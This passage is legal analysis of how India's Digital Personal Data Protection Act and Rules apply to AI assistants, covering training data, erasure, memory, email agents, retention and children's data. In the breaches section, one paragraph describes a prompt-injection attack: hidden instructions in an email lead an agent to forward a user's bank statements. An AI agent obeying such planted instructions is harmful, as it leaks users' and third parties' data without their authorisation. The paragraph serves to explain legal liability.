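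The necessity requirement is the bigger obstacle. A company that trains an assistant to sell it has a commercial purpose, even if its staff are called researchers and publish papers about it. The Schedule also limits the data to what the purpose requires, but a provider that uses a crawler collects nearly everything in case it proves useful. A lab that tests how often a small model repeats telephone numbers would probably qualify for the exemption, but the training run for next year's commercial assistant probably would not. A provider that moved a model from the first kind of project to the second would lose the exemption for any data it kept using.

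### Calls to widen or narrow the exclusion

In August 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), a trade body, asked MeitY to amend the Act so that companies could train and fine-tune models on publicly available personal data. According to The Week's *Ambiguities in DPDP Act to publicly available data pose practical challenges* (2025), IAMAI argued that even data published under a legal duty gets shared again by other routes, so an AI company cannot tell where it came from, and that small companies would suffer most. Not all IAMAI members agreed. Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment held different views, according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*.

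IAMAI also suggested an interim exemption, which the government will have the power to grant. Section 17(5) lets the government declare that any provision of the Act does not apply to a company or class of companies for a stated period. It can make such declarations for five years, which under section 1(2) run from when section 17 takes effect in May 2027. The government could therefore grant an exemption for AI training on the day the duties begin or at any time until 2032. Section 17(3) is less useful to providers because it lets the government excuse startups from giving notices and from some erasure duties, but not from having a lawful ground.

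Darugar and Rajkotwala criticise the same clause for the opposite reason. They complain that the Act protects people least where their data is most exposed. They want the Data Protection Board to treat data as "made publicly available" only when the person meaningfully chose to make it public, which would exclude data exposed by platform defaults or by accident. They accept that the Board could go no further, since only Parliament could restrict training on data that people did choose to publish. Anandan is concerned about the government's power to switch off parts of the Act, which is among the provisions being challenged in the Supreme Court.

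The critics are right that collecting scattered facts can do harm that no single fact does. Meera may not mind that one website shows where she works and another shows her morning running route, but she might mind an assistant that gives a stranger both. The industry is also right that nobody can apply the present test by looking only at the page. But its proposed exemption for all training on public data goes too far. It would exempt the largest companies as well as the startups IAMAI says it is worried about, and it would cover the hospital photograph as well as the blog.

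### Training on users' conversations

A provider can at least ask its own users for consent to train on their data. The IBA article argues that a provider does not need consent to answer a prompt, because a user who types personal details into it has voluntarily provided them for that purpose under section 7(a). That reading is sensible, but it does not cover training a later model, which is a different purpose.

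The law firm JSA (2024) noted that companies commonly train models on data they collected for another purpose. Once the Act applies, they will need either specific consent for the training or a legitimate use that covers it. Siddiqui, in *India's AI companies have a data privacy problem*, gives the example of someone who joins an app to track her monthly spending. Years later, the company trains a credit-scoring model on her purchases. He argues that the consent she gave at sign-up does not cover this training.

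From May 2027, a provider that asks users for consent to train on their data must give them a notice that itemises the data, states the purpose, and can be understood without reading anything else. "To improve our services" is probably too vague a purpose, but "to train future models on your conversations" is probably specific enough. Consent also requires a clear affirmative action, so a training setting that is on by default does not qualify.

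It is less clear whether a provider may refuse to serve people who do not consent to training. Section 6 requires consent to be free and unconditional, which suggests that the provider may not refuse. The section also limits consent to the data needed for the stated purpose. In Parliament's illustration, a patient agrees to let a telemedicine app see her contact list, but her consent does not cover the list because the app can treat her without it. An assistant can likewise answer a question without training on it. A provider might reply that training is a separate stated purpose that does require the conversations. The illustration still seems to me to favour the user, because the app had also asked for the contact list separately.

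Providers with years of stored conversations can also argue that section 5(2) lets them train on that data. If a user consented before the Act took effect, the company must send her a notice as soon as reasonably practicable, but it may go on processing her data until she withdraws consent. Parliament did not say whether the old consent has to meet the new standard. If it doesn't, a provider could keep training on conversations from 2024 under terms that hardly anyone read, unless users withdrew consent. If the new standard does apply, most of those conversations are unusable. This stricter reading is a real risk for providers because, under section 6(10), a company whose user disputes consent has to prove that it gave notice and obtained consent in accordance with the Act.

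A user can consent only to the processing of her own data, but people also tell assistants about their sisters' divorces and their colleagues' drinking. The sister is a separate data principal who has not consented. A careful provider would have to remove other people's data before training, which is hard when the conversation is about them.

The problem arises mainly in consumer products. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic makes a similar commitment, according to *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* by iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank.

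### Erasure from a trained model

Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. After a user withdraws consent, the provider must stop processing her data within a reasonable time and erase it, unless a law requires the provider to keep it. Rule 8(3) of the DPDP Rules is one such law. It requires companies to keep personal data and logs for at least a year from the date of processing, for certain government purposes, even if the user deletes her account. The provider might therefore keep a user's conversations for months after she withdraws consent, but it cannot train on them during that time.

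Deleting the stored conversation is routine, but removing what a model has already learned from it is difficult. The conversation's influence is spread across all of the model's numerical settings, called weights, and mixed with that of every other document. iSPIRT says that removing it remains an unsolved problem unless the company retrains the whole model, at a cost of millions of dollars. Cheaper techniques can stop a model from repeating a given text, but it is hard to prove that they have removed everything the model learned from it.

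The Act does not mention models, so whether a model contains personal data depends on the Act's general definitions. Data is personal if it concerns someone whom it helps to identify, and the Act defines data broadly enough to include information that only machines can process. If the right prompt makes a model produce a user's telephone number, the weights represent that number in some form, and the duty to erase plausibly covers them. iSPIRT notes that attackers have extracted real names and telephone numbers from trained models. But if a user's conversation left nothing in the model that anyone could retrieve, it is difficult to say that the model still contains data about her.

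Under section 6(5), withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a training run that had valid consent at the time stays lawful. It is unclear whether running the finished model counts as continuing to process the user's data. Most likely, the provider will delete the stored copies when the law allows, leave them out of the next training run, and block or remove any of the data that the current model can still reproduce. A duty to retrain after every withdrawal would make training on conversations practically impossible, and the Board would need clearer wording in the Act to impose one.

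People whose data a provider scraped have fewer rights than its users. The rights to find out what data a company holds (section 11) and to have it erased (section 12) belong to people who previously consented to the processing or who voluntarily provided their data under section 7(a). Meera did neither, so she has no right to have the provider delete the hospital photograph or to be told whether it has it. If she finds out about the photograph some other way, she can still complain to the provider, and then to the Board, that it processed her data without a lawful ground.

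### Copyright as a second limit

Copyright protects the author of a text, not the person it describes, so it can prevent a provider from using records that the DPDP Act allows it to use. Meera's blog post is outside the DPDP Act, but she owns the copyright in it. Her friend owns the copyright in his photograph. The court order is the easiest of the three to use, since the Copyright Act generally allows people to reproduce judgments.

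ANI's suit against OpenAI, which began in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, is mainly about whether training a model infringes copyright. ANI says OpenAI copied its reports to train ChatGPT. The July 2026 ruling on a temporary injunction did not finally decide the matter, and the main suit continues. The parties dispute, among other things, whether Indian copyright law applies to training done abroad. Section 3(b) of the DPDP Act will settle the equivalent question for personal data, but the Copyright Act has no such clause.

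In December 2025, a committee of the commerce ministry's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access. Copyright owners could not refuse, but would receive royalties through a central collecting body. Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act to introduce the licence. Nasscom, the software industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception that would let developers train without paying.

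A copyright licence would not cover the use of personal data. If the news agency ANI licensed its whole archive to OpenAI, OpenAI would still not have permission from the people in the stories.

### What the October 2026 handbook offers

To address the shortage of lawful training data, the government has proposed a way for institutions to make their data available for AI training without handing it over. On 30 October 2026 MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training, which the ministry prepared with iSPIRT. The handbook is a non-binding draft for discussion. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) says the framework is meant for data now locked inside hospitals, banks and public agencies. The framework's creators estimate that it could be worth $500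 billion by 2030, a figure best treated as promotional.

In the proposed system, a hospital would offer a dataset through an exchange platform and sign an electronic contract with a developer. Software could read the contract and enforce its limits on the developer. The developer's model would then train inside a secure computing environment, so the model travels to the data, as the government's principal scientific adviser explained in Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). The system would also record where the data came from and what permissions applied, a record that a web crawler usually lacks.

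The last component is differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training so that the finished model would be almost the same without any one person's record. This would make erasure less of a problem, because the model would contain very little about any one patient. According to the handbook, removing names is not enough, since people can often be re-identified from the data that is left.

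None of this creates a new lawful ground. A hospital that prepares its patients' records for training is processing personal data that most of them gave for treatment. iSPIRT accepts that consent remains necessary where the law requires it, but argues that relying on consent alone can badly skew a dataset. When a Canadian stroke registry required patients to opt in, 6.9% of those who consented died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not consent, so the registry was missing many of the sickest people. This is a good argument for medical research, where doctors most need to learn about the missing patients, but a poor one for training a chatbot on the data of people who refused.

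The research exemption suits a hospital project better than web scraping, because the project has a limited dataset and a definite purpose. The exemption is a more doubtful fit for banking. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that pilots are planned in finance as well as healthcare. If a bank used a borrower's record to train a credit model and then to decide on her next loan, it would be making the kind of decision that section 17(2)(b) rules out.

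The handbook is of little use so far to the provider of a general assistant. The worked examples in iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training*, an undated post about the software, are a Covid-19 model, brain tumour scans and credit risk. The post lists support for fine-tuning language models as "to be added soon".

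## What must an assistant do with what users tell it?

The DPDP Act will govern how a provider handles its users' conversations, even if the provider never trains on them. The provider will need an adult user's consent or another lawful ground, such as that she volunteered the data. It will then have to secure what she types, keep it for at least a year, correct or erase it when she asks, and tell her if it leaks. The government has notified these duties, but they do not take effect until May 2027.

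India's data protection rules suit an online shop, which knows what data it needs and why, but they work much less well for an assistant that remembers things between conversations, reads a user's email or makes claims about people who have never used it.

### One conversation, from notice to complaint

Suppose Farida, a pharmacist in Lucknow, opens an account with an AI assistant in June 2027. She asks about her migraines, turns on its memory, and connects her email so the assistant can find a hospital bill.

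| Step | Provision | What the provider must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Section 5, rule 3 | Itemise the data and purposes, in English or any of 22 other languages | With or before the request for consent |
| Consent | Section 6, or section 7(a) for volunteered data | Have a lawful ground | Before processing |
| Storage | Section 8(5), rules 6 and 8(3) | Encrypt or mask data, control access, keep data and logs | At least one year |
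| Sharing | Sections 8(1) to 8(3) and 11 | Have a contract with each processor; name recipients if asked | None fixed |
| Withdrawal of consent | Sections 6(4) to 6(6) and 8(7) | Stop processing and erase | A reasonable time, after any compulsory retention |
| Correction or erasure | Section 12, rule 14 | Correct, complete, update or erase | None fixed |
| Breach | Section 8(6), rule 7 | Tell the users affected and the Data Protection Board | Without delay; full report to the Board within 72 hours |
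| Complaint | Section 13, rule 14(3) | Respond | 90 days at most |

The notice must make sense by itself, so the provider cannot bury it in the terms of service. A shop can easily itemise a name, an address and a card number, but an assistant's provider cannot know what a user will type. Describing the data as "anything you tell us" would be honest but hardly itemised, and a list running from blood groups to salaries would be unreadable. A sensible notice would probably list the sources of data, such as messages, uploaded files, saved memories and connected accounts, and give the purpose of each. The provider's own model could translate the notice in seconds, but the provider bears the risk of a bad translation into a language such as Santali, because it has to prove in a dispute that it gave proper notice.

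The provider may not need consent to answer an ordinary question, because Farida has volunteered her data for that purpose under section 7(a). This ground matters more in India than in the EU because, as Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* notes, the Act has no "contractual necessity" ground for delivering a service that a customer signed up for. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *India’s new privacy law is here*, a company that does not rely on consent does not have to give notice either.

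The Act's definitions make that last point less certain. Section 7(a) allows processing for a "specified purpose", which section 2(za) defines as the purpose in the company's notice, so section 7(a) may require a notice. Parliament probably didn't intend that, because its example for section 7(a) is a pharmacy customer who receives no notice. A provider can avoid the uncertainty by giving every user a notice.

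Farida could also manage her consents through a consent manager, which must keep a record of her choices for at least seven years and must not be able to read the data that passes through its platform.

Section 11 entitles a user to a summary of the data the provider holds about her and the names of the companies that received it, but not to a transcript. Under section 14, she can nominate someone to exercise her rights if she dies or loses capacity, and that person could have her conversations erased. Corrections and erasures have no deadline, which is a weakness. The ninety-day limit applies only to grievances, so a user whose request goes unanswered has to complain before any deadline applies.

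### Memory and the purposes it serves

An assistant with memory saves facts from one conversation and uses them in later ones. Suppose Farida mentions her migraines to ask about a medicine. Over the next six months, the assistant uses that fact to suggest a recipe, advise her on a job with night shifts, and choose an advertisement for painkillers.

Section 7(a) probably does not cover all of these uses. In another of Parliament's illustrations, a woman gives an estate agent her details so that he can find her a flat, and he must stop processing them once she tells him she no longer needs help. Farida volunteered the fact about her migraines to get an answer to a question about medicine. If she had typed "remember that I get migraines", she would have volunteered it for the assistant's memory. When the assistant saves a fact unprompted, the provider needs her consent.

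That consent must be specific, and it covers only the data that the stated purpose requires. "To personalise your experience" is too broad a purpose because it would cover the recipe, the job and the advertisement. A provider could ask separately for every use, but hardly anyone would read so many requests. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for one consent for improving answers, which people expect a memory to do, and another for advertising, though the Act does not settle whether that is enough.

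If Farida turned memory on with one tap, she must be able to withdraw her consent about as easily. The provider then has to stop using the saved notes. This includes conclusions the assistant drew, such as that she is anxious about money, because the Act's definition of data includes opinions. Under section 6(5) she bears the consequences of withdrawing, so she can't complain that the answers became less personal.

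### Other people's data, and agents that read email

Farida also tells the assistant that her mother has dementia. Her mother has not consented, and section 7(a) covers only people who provide their own data. Ordinary advice about caring for a parent also falls outside the provisions for emergencies and legal claims. Section 7(f) would let the provider process her mother's data to respond to an emergency, such as a collapse. Section 17(1)(a) would lift most of the provider's duties over her landlord's data if Farida were pursuing a legal claim against the landlord and the claim required processing that data.

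The provider chooses the model, the servers and how long to keep the chat, so it helps determine the means of processing even if Farida determines the purpose. This counts against the provider's best argument, that it is only a tool she uses for a domestic purpose, which the Act exempts.

A strict reading would leave the provider with no lawful ground whenever a user mentioned a relative. Email services and note-taking apps would have the same problem, so the Board will probably avoid that reading. The provider's argument still weakens the more it uses the information for its own benefit. It serves Farida's purpose when it answers her and lets her reread the chat, but not when it builds a profile of her mother to sell care products.

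Email makes the problem much larger. An agent, meaning an assistant that carries out tasks using a person's accounts, may open hundreds of messages to find one hospital bill. Some will be from a colleague about his divorce. Farida can consent to the processing of her own data but not his. Her consent is also limited to what the task requires, so the agent should search for the hospital's name and leave other messages unopened. Indexing the whole mailbox in case she asks something later is much harder to justify.

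If the mailbox belongs to Farida's employer, the domestic exemption does not apply. The employer is the data fiduciary for its customers' messages, and Farida has passed them to a company it may have no contract with. Section 8(2) requires a contract before a processor handles data on a fiduciary's behalf. Employers will probably respond by blocking consumer assistants from work accounts, as some already do for other reasons.

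### When an answer about a person is wrong

Section 8(3) requires a data fiduciary to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if the data is likely to be used for a decision that affects the person, or if the fiduciary is likely to disclose it to another fiduciary. The second condition is easier to apply. If an agent enters the wrong date of birth on a hospital's booking form, the agent's provider has disclosed inaccurate data to another fiduciary.

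The first is harder. Dr Rao, the dentist whom an assistant falsely described as a convicted fraudster, lost a patient because of the answer. The patient's decision affected Dr Rao, and section 8(3) does not specify who must make the decision. A provider could reply that Parliament had in mind the records that banks and employers rely on, and that a chance question about a dentist is not "likely" to lead to a decision. That reply is fairly weak, since people often ask about dentists to choose one. It would be hopeless for an assistant sold to landlords for screening tenants.

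Section 8(3) also requires providers to "ensure" that data is accurate, whereas MeitY's standards for research require only "reasonable efforts". No provider can ensure that a model never makes a false statement about anyone. The Board will most likely look at what the provider did to prevent errors and how it responded to complaints, although the wording would let it be harsher.

Even so, Dr Rao has no right to a correction, because she never gave the provider her data or her consent. She can still complain, but any penalty goes to the government, so she would have to sue for defamation to get compensation.

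Farida is in a better position if the assistant has saved something false about her, such as that she has epilepsy. The provider must correct the record if she asks, although section 15 obliges her to supply only "verifiably authentic" information when requesting a correction. Demanding a doctor's letter would be absurd, and a provider can avoid deciding what proof to require by letting users edit their saved memories themselves.

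### How long the provider keeps conversations

Rule 8(3) will require the provider to keep a copy of a chat, along with traffic data and logs, for at least a year, even if the user deletes the chat. MeitY's draft required a year's retention only for the logs and data needed to detect and investigate unauthorised access, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. Rule 6 still contains that requirement, in addition to the broader one in rule 8(3).

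The broader duty serves the government. Bar and Bench's *MeitY notifies final Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* lists use of the data by the State as one of the three purposes in the Rules. Rule 23 lets the government demand information from a provider for the same purposes. The government can also forbid the provider to tell the user about the demand if doing so could harm national security.

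The one-year retention rule works badly for assistants. A "temporary chat" that is deleted after a few weeks would break the rule unless the provider kept a hidden copy. The year runs from each act of processing, so if the assistant used Farida's migraine note yesterday and she deletes it today, the provider must keep it for almost another year. Read literally, the rule even makes an agent's provider keep the colleague's email about his divorce, which the agent had no need to open. Someone could challenge the rule on the ground that it undoes the Act's duty to erase. The government would answer that section 8(7) allows retention that "any law" requires, and that the rule counts as law.

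Rule 8(3) also requires erasure after the year unless another law requires the data to be kept. Read literally, this would make a provider delete Farida's chat history every year, even if she wanted to keep it. The rule is better read as applying to the copies a provider keeps for the government, because another part of rule 8 lets some large platforms hold inactive users' data for three years.

The three-year erasure rule covers e-commerce entities and social media intermediaries with at least 20 million registered users in India, and online gaming intermediaries with at least 5 million. They must erase a user's data after three years of inactivity, with 48 hours' warning, but may keep what she needs to access her account. The three years cannot start before the Rules commenced, so no erasure is due before November 2028.

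A stand-alone assistant is probably not a social media intermediary, which the IT Rules define as an intermediary that mainly or solely connects users with each other. The three-year rule is more likely to cover an assistant run by a social network, because it applies to nearly all the purposes for which the network processes data. A large assistant that sells subscriptions or lets people shop in the chat arguably falls into the e-commerce category, which covers anyone who operates a digital platform for buying or selling goods or services.

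There is no fixed limit on how long an assistant outside these categories may keep data. Section 8(7) requires its provider to erase data once it is reasonable to assume that the data's purpose is over. For a chat history, that could be when Farida closes her account, which she may never do.

### Breaches and complaints

If a software fault shows a stranger the titles of a user's chats, that counts as a personal data breach, even if nobody else sees them. The company must report it however small the harm, as Mondaq's *A closer look at the DPDP Rules 2025* points out.

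The shortest deadline is already in force and comes from a separate set of rules. Directions issued in 2022 require companies to report specified cybersecurity incidents within six hours to CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team. *Navigating legal liabilities*, by Dhingra and Upadhyay, discusses this deadline alongside the duties that begin in 2027. From then on, the provider must tell Farida without delay what happened, how it may affect her, what the provider has done and how she can protect herself.

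Agents create a less familiar kind of breach, in which nobody breaks into the provider's servers. A stranger can send Farida an email containing hidden instructions, and an agent that reads it may obey and forward her bank statements to him. This is a breach because the disclosure is unauthorised. If the forwarded messages also concern her mother and her colleague, the provider must notify them too. Rule 7 requires it to do so through their user accounts or the contact details they registered, but her mother and colleague have neither.

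Farida must complain to the provider before she can go to the Board. The Board then has six months to finish its inquiry and can extend that by up to three months at a time. If the provider and the Board both took their full time without an extension, a complaint made at the end of June 2027 would be decided in about March 2028.

### Businesses that build on another company's model

Suppose a chain of eye clinics offers an appointment assistant built on a model it rents from another company. As the data fiduciary, the chain must give patients notice, have a lawful ground for processing their data, answer their requests and warn them of a breach, even if the model company was entirely at fault. Dadu (2026), in *Third-Party Data Processors And Privacy Compliance*, observes that businesses now rarely process personal data entirely on systems they own, so this will be the usual arrangement.

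The model company's duties come mainly from its contract with the clinics. Dhingra and Upadhyay advise fiduciaries to require equivalent security, immediate notice of incidents, and help with erasure, users' rights and audits. A small chain may not be able to negotiate these terms with a very large supplier, but the chain is still responsible.

Data retention is likely to cause disputes. Some businesses choose a model company because it promises to store nothing. But in MeitY's illustration of rule 8(3), a company that hosts its customer records with a cloud provider must ensure that the provider also keeps the data and logs for a year. If the same duty applies to a rented model, the model company could not promise zero retention for Indian users' personal data.

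A model company that uses the patients' messages to improve its own products becomes a fiduciary too. Scanning the messages for misuse is a borderline case, because the scanning protects the model company but the clinics could also instruct the company to do it on their behalf.

### Significant data fiduciaries

The government has not designated any significant data fiduciary. Section 10, which gives it the power to do so, takes effect only in May 2027. MeitY has proposed designating companies sooner, bringing compliance deadlines forward into 2026 and restricting some data transfers abroad, according to Chambers' *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline*. There is no sign that MeitY adopted the plan, and in September 2026 Sharma still gave May 2027 as the date for the main duties.

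The largest assistants are obvious candidates for designation as significant data fiduciaries. In deciding, the government can consider the volume and sensitivity of a company's data, the risk to people's rights and to electoral democracy, and national security. ChatGPT's many Indian users tell it about their health, money and politics. A model company that acts only as a processor for other businesses is not eligible on that basis, even if it handles more conversations than any fiduciary.

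A designated provider must appoint an independent data auditor and a data protection officer who is based in India and answers to its board of directors. Every twelve months it must carry out an audit and a data protection impact assessment, which describes how it processes data and manages the risks to users' rights. The Data Protection Board receives the significant findings.

The Removal of Difficulties Order of 2026 also deals with these audits. India Briefing describes it as clarifying the existing obligations. Those obligations were unclear, because section 10 of the Act lists the independent auditor's "data audit" separately from a "periodic audit", while rule 13 mentions a single yearly audit without saying who performs it. An order under section 43 must be consistent with the Act, so it cannot abolish the auditor or the periodic audit, both of which section 10 requires.

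Rule 13(3) comes closest to regulating the model itself. A significant data fiduciary must check that its technical measures, including "algorithmic software", are not likely to endanger the rights of data principals. The rule covers software for storing, displaying, modifying or sharing personal data, among other things, and an assistant with a memory does all four. The rule does not mention generating or inferring data. If "rights" means only those in the Act, the provider would test whether corrections reach every saved note and whether one user can extract another's memories. If the word also covers equality or a broader right to privacy, the provider would have to test for biased advice as well. The narrower reading fits the Act better, since its third chapter sets out the "rights" of data principals.

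The rules on transferring data abroad could prove the most expensive to follow. The Act allows transfers by default, which suits providers that run their models outside India. Once section 16 takes effect, the government can restrict transfers to particular countries, and rule 15 will let it set conditions on making data available to foreign states and bodies they control. An American provider could then face a US court order for Farida's chats and an Indian order restricting their release.

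Rule 13(4) lets the government, on a committee's recommendation, specify personal data that significant data fiduciaries must keep in India, along with the traffic data about its movement. The government cannot use this power before May 2027. If it chose health data, the provider would have to recognise Farida's migraine question as health data before her message left the country. Running the whole service for Indian users on servers in India would be simpler, but the provider would need enough computing power there to serve all of them.

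## What changes when the user is under 18?

Farida, the pharmacist with migraines, could open her account alone because she is an adult. If she were seventeen, the provider would need a parent's permission before processing anything she typed. It also could not track her behaviour or show her targeted advertisements, even if her parents agreed. These duties come from section 9 of the DPDP Act, which the government has notified but which does not take effect until May 2027.

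The law is fairly clear about what a provider must do once it knows a user is a child, but it does not specify how the provider should find out. That gap will probably cause more trouble than the rest of section 9 combined.

### What section 9 requires

India's Parliament made no separate provision for teenagers, so the same duties cover a six-year-old and a seventeen-year-old university student. Economic Laws Practice (2026), a law firm, points out that other countries often set the age limit at thirteen or sixteen instead of eighteen.

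Section 9(1) requires verifiable parental consent "before processing any personal data of a child". A provider can often rely on an adult having volunteered her data, but section 9(1) has no such exception for children. The duty also applies to children who joined earlier, because storing their old chats is processing. A fifteen-year-old who clicked "I agree" in 2026 did not give a parent's consent.

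Section 9(2) prohibits processing that is likely to harm a child's well-being, which Parliament did not define. If an assistant saves a girl's worries about her weight and uses them to recommend crash diets, the provider is clearly processing her data in a harmful way. If the assistant gives the same bad advice to everyone who asks about diets, the harm comes from the answer and has little to do with her data. The Board could still apply the section, because the provider processed her question to produce the answer, but this would stretch a data protection law quite far.

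Section 9(3) bans tracking and behavioural monitoring of children, and targeted advertising directed at them. A parent cannot waive the ban, because section 6(2) makes consent invalid to the extent that it infringes the Act.

A provider can get a lower age limit only under section 9(5). If the government is satisfied that the provider processes children's data in a "verifiably safe" manner, it can exempt the provider from some or all of the consent and tracking duties for users above an age the government chooses. For example, it could let a homework assistant admit sixteen-year-olds without a parent's consent but keep the ban on tracking them. The government cannot use this power before May 2027, and the DPDP Rules do not specify how a provider would prove that its processing is safe.

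### Checking the parent

Rule 10, which takes effect with section 9, covers how a provider checks the identity and age of the person who gives consent. The Gazette of India's *DPDP Rules 2025* (2025) allows the provider to use reliable details it already holds. Otherwise, the person can supply the details directly or through a virtual token, a code that represents those details and is issued by a body that the law or the government has entrusted with the task.

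Suppose Kabir, a fifteen-year-old in Jaipur, tries to open an account with an AI assistant in June 2027. He gives his real age and names his mother, Sunita. If she already uses the assistant and the provider has reliable proof of her identity and age, the provider only has to check its records. An email address and a date of birth she typed in herself would hardly count as reliable proof.

If Sunita has no account, the examples in rule 10 require the provider to check her against official identity details or a token. She can use DigiLocker, the government's online store for official documents. *Digital Guardianship in Motion* (2025), a post on the legal blog LawWeb, suggests that the provider could send her there to log in with Aadhaar, the national identity number, and choose to share proof of her age and identity. The provider would then receive confirmation that a verified adult has consented,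 without seeing her details. Keeping her details from the provider would be the best design, but rule 10 does not require it. The rule does require the parent to be "identifiable if required" under Indian law, so somebody must be able to connect the token to her name.

Economic Laws Practice also suggests using one-time passcodes to authenticate the adult. A passcode sent to Sunita's phone proves only that someone has the phone, and that person may well be Kabir.

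None of these methods shows that Sunita is Kabir's mother. The provider has to check that the person "identifying herself as the parent" is an identifiable adult, and Kabir's nineteen-year-old cousin would pass that check. MeitY was stricter about guardians of people with disabilities. Rule 11 requires the provider to verify that a court or other authority appointed the guardian. Requiring similar proof from parents would mean collecting birth certificates for millions of children, and a leak of those would probably do more harm than a few relatives posing as parents.

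The Removal of Difficulties Order of 2026 clarifies both kinds of consent, according to India Briefing. It cannot override section 9, so providers will still need verifiable consent for users under eighteen. Only Parliament could lower that age for everyone.

### Schools, clinics and email

Section 9(4) lets the government exempt classes of organisation, and particular purposes, from the consent duty and the tracking ban, but not from the ban on harmful processing. Rule 12 and the Fourth Schedule to the Rules list these exemptions, which also start in May 2027. To lift the ban on harmful processing, the government would have to use its broader powers in section 17, which include temporarily suspending any provision of the Act for a particular company.

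The exempt organisations are mostly in healthcare, education and childcare. A hospital that runs its own assistant for young patients could qualify, but only to the extent that it needs their data to protect their health. A company whose chatbot only talks to teenagers about their feelings is not a "mental health establishment", so it would need parental consent.

Schools are the most important case. If a school gives its pupils an assistant for practising algebra, the school is normally the data fiduciary and the company that provides the assistant is its processor. The exemption should then cover monitoring the company does for the school's educational activities or pupils' safety. It would not cover the company's use of pupils' work to improve its own products.

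The condition on the schools exemption restricts the exempt processing to "tracking and behavioural monitoring". Read literally, it lets the school watch how Kabir solves equations without asking Sunita, but requires her consent to store his essay on the Mughals. MeitY can't have intended this, but a cautious school would ask for consent anyway.

Companies that sell tutoring directly to families are harder to classify. The Schedule defines an educational institution as an institution of learning that imparts education, including vocational education. A company with teachers and courses has a decent claim to meet that definition, but a general assistant that explains trigonometry among other tasks does not.

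Creating an email account is one of the exempt purposes, provided that the account's use "is limited to communication by email". Many email services now include an assistant. A child could open an account without her parents' consent, but the provider would need their consent before letting her use the assistant.

### From homework to distress

Suppose Sunita passes the check and agrees. Kabir uses the assistant for trigonometry through June and July, and in August he tells it that he is not coping.

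| Step | Know or ask | Store | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir signs up | His age and who his parent is | Only what the checks need | The chat, until a parent consents |
| Sunita consents | That she is an identifiable adult and agrees to each stated purpose | Proof of the notice and her consent | Targeted advertising and tracking |
| Kabir asks about homework | Nothing more | The chat and its logs, for at least a year | Profiles built by observing him |
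| The assistant offers to remember things | Whether he or Sunita wants it to | Facts he asks it to save | Automatic memory, to be safe |
| Kabir speaks of distress | Whether he is in immediate danger | As little as possible beyond the chat | Harmful answers |
| Kabir turns eighteen | Whether he consents for himself | Proof of his consent | His mother's control of the account |

The last row is a precaution, because Parliament did not specify whether a parent's consent lapses when a child turns eighteen. Once Kabir is eighteen, he alone is the data principal, and the provider may have to prove that he consented.

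The middle rows depend on what "tracking" and "behavioural monitoring" mean, and neither the Act nor the Rules define them. The more natural meaning is observing someone in order to learn about him, rather than keeping any record of what he does over time. The wider reading is difficult to accept because it would bar the provider from keeping even a child's chat history, while rule 8(3) requires the provider to keep personal data and logs for a year.

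On that reading, some forms of memory are lawful. When Kabir types "remember that I'm in class 10", he is telling the assistant what to save, so the provider can keep the note if Sunita's consent covers memory. But if the assistant uses the fact that he always writes after midnight to infer that he is anxious, it has been monitoring him.

A personalised tutor falls between these two. Suppose the assistant notices over several weeks that Kabir confuses sine and cosine, and starts giving him extra practice. Although this helps him, it probably counts as behavioural monitoring. The Fourth Schedule exempts schools that monitor pupils for educational purposes, and they would not need an exemption if tracking a pupil's progress were already allowed. The provider of a general assistant has no such exemption. The assistant can adapt to his mistakes within one conversation, since it has to read the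 conversation to answer him, but keeping a profile of them all summer is probably unlawful. Sunita could not authorise the profile even if she were paying for the tutoring.

An advertisement for a geometry set that appears beside any question about triangles is arguably not targeted at the child who asked, because it is matched only to the topic. If it appears because the child has struggled with triangles since June, it is clearly targeted. A provider can avoid this dispute by showing children no advertisements.

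In August, Kabir writes that he has hardly slept and sometimes wishes he weren't alive. *Children, AI, And Online Safety* (Srivastava, 2026) begins with a similar case, a child who confides in a chatbot about loneliness and a fight at school. The provider will want its software to scan Kabir's messages for signs of self-harm, which looks a lot like monitoring.

An exemption covers at least part of this. A provider may track or monitor a child as far as necessary to ensure that information, services or advertisements likely to harm his well-being are "not accessible" to him. So the software can detect Kabir's distress and block an answer about methods of suicide. It can probably also move him to a stricter version of the assistant for a while. The exemption is a weaker basis for a score of his mood that the provider updates for months. The provider could argue that long, intimate chats are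 a harmful service for some children, and that it can't tell when to end them without such a score. But it would have to show that nothing less would work, and a temporary flag is much easier to defend.

The exemption covers blocking access, not sending Sunita an alert. But the Act includes a child's parents in the definition of data principal, so the provider would not be passing Kabir's data to an outsider. Economic Laws Practice's *Processing of children's personal data under the DPDP Act* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the child, the parent or both together exercise the child's rights. If Sunita can exercise them alone, she can ask for a summary of everything her son has told the assistant. Some teenagers would stop confiding in it if they knew this. If a parent is causing a child's distress, an automatic alert could endanger the child, and section 9(2) might then prohibit it.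 A provider would do better to give Kabir a helpline number first, which requires no further data, and to alert parents only to serious and immediate risks.

In an emergency, section 7(f) allows processing without the data principal's consent, and a separate exemption lets a provider find a child's real-time location for the child's safety. But section 9(1) has no general exception for emergencies. If Kabir had lied about his age to get in, a literal reading would require the provider to find his parents and get their consent before processing a message about suicide. The Board seems very unlikely to penalise a company for answering him.

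If a child tells an assistant about sexual abuse, the company may have to report it. The Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act, 2012, which is in force, requires anyone who knows of such an offence to report it. The Fourth Schedule to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025, exempts processing that a company needs to carry out a legal duty in the interests of a child. It is an open question whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed.

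### How does a provider learn that a user is a child?

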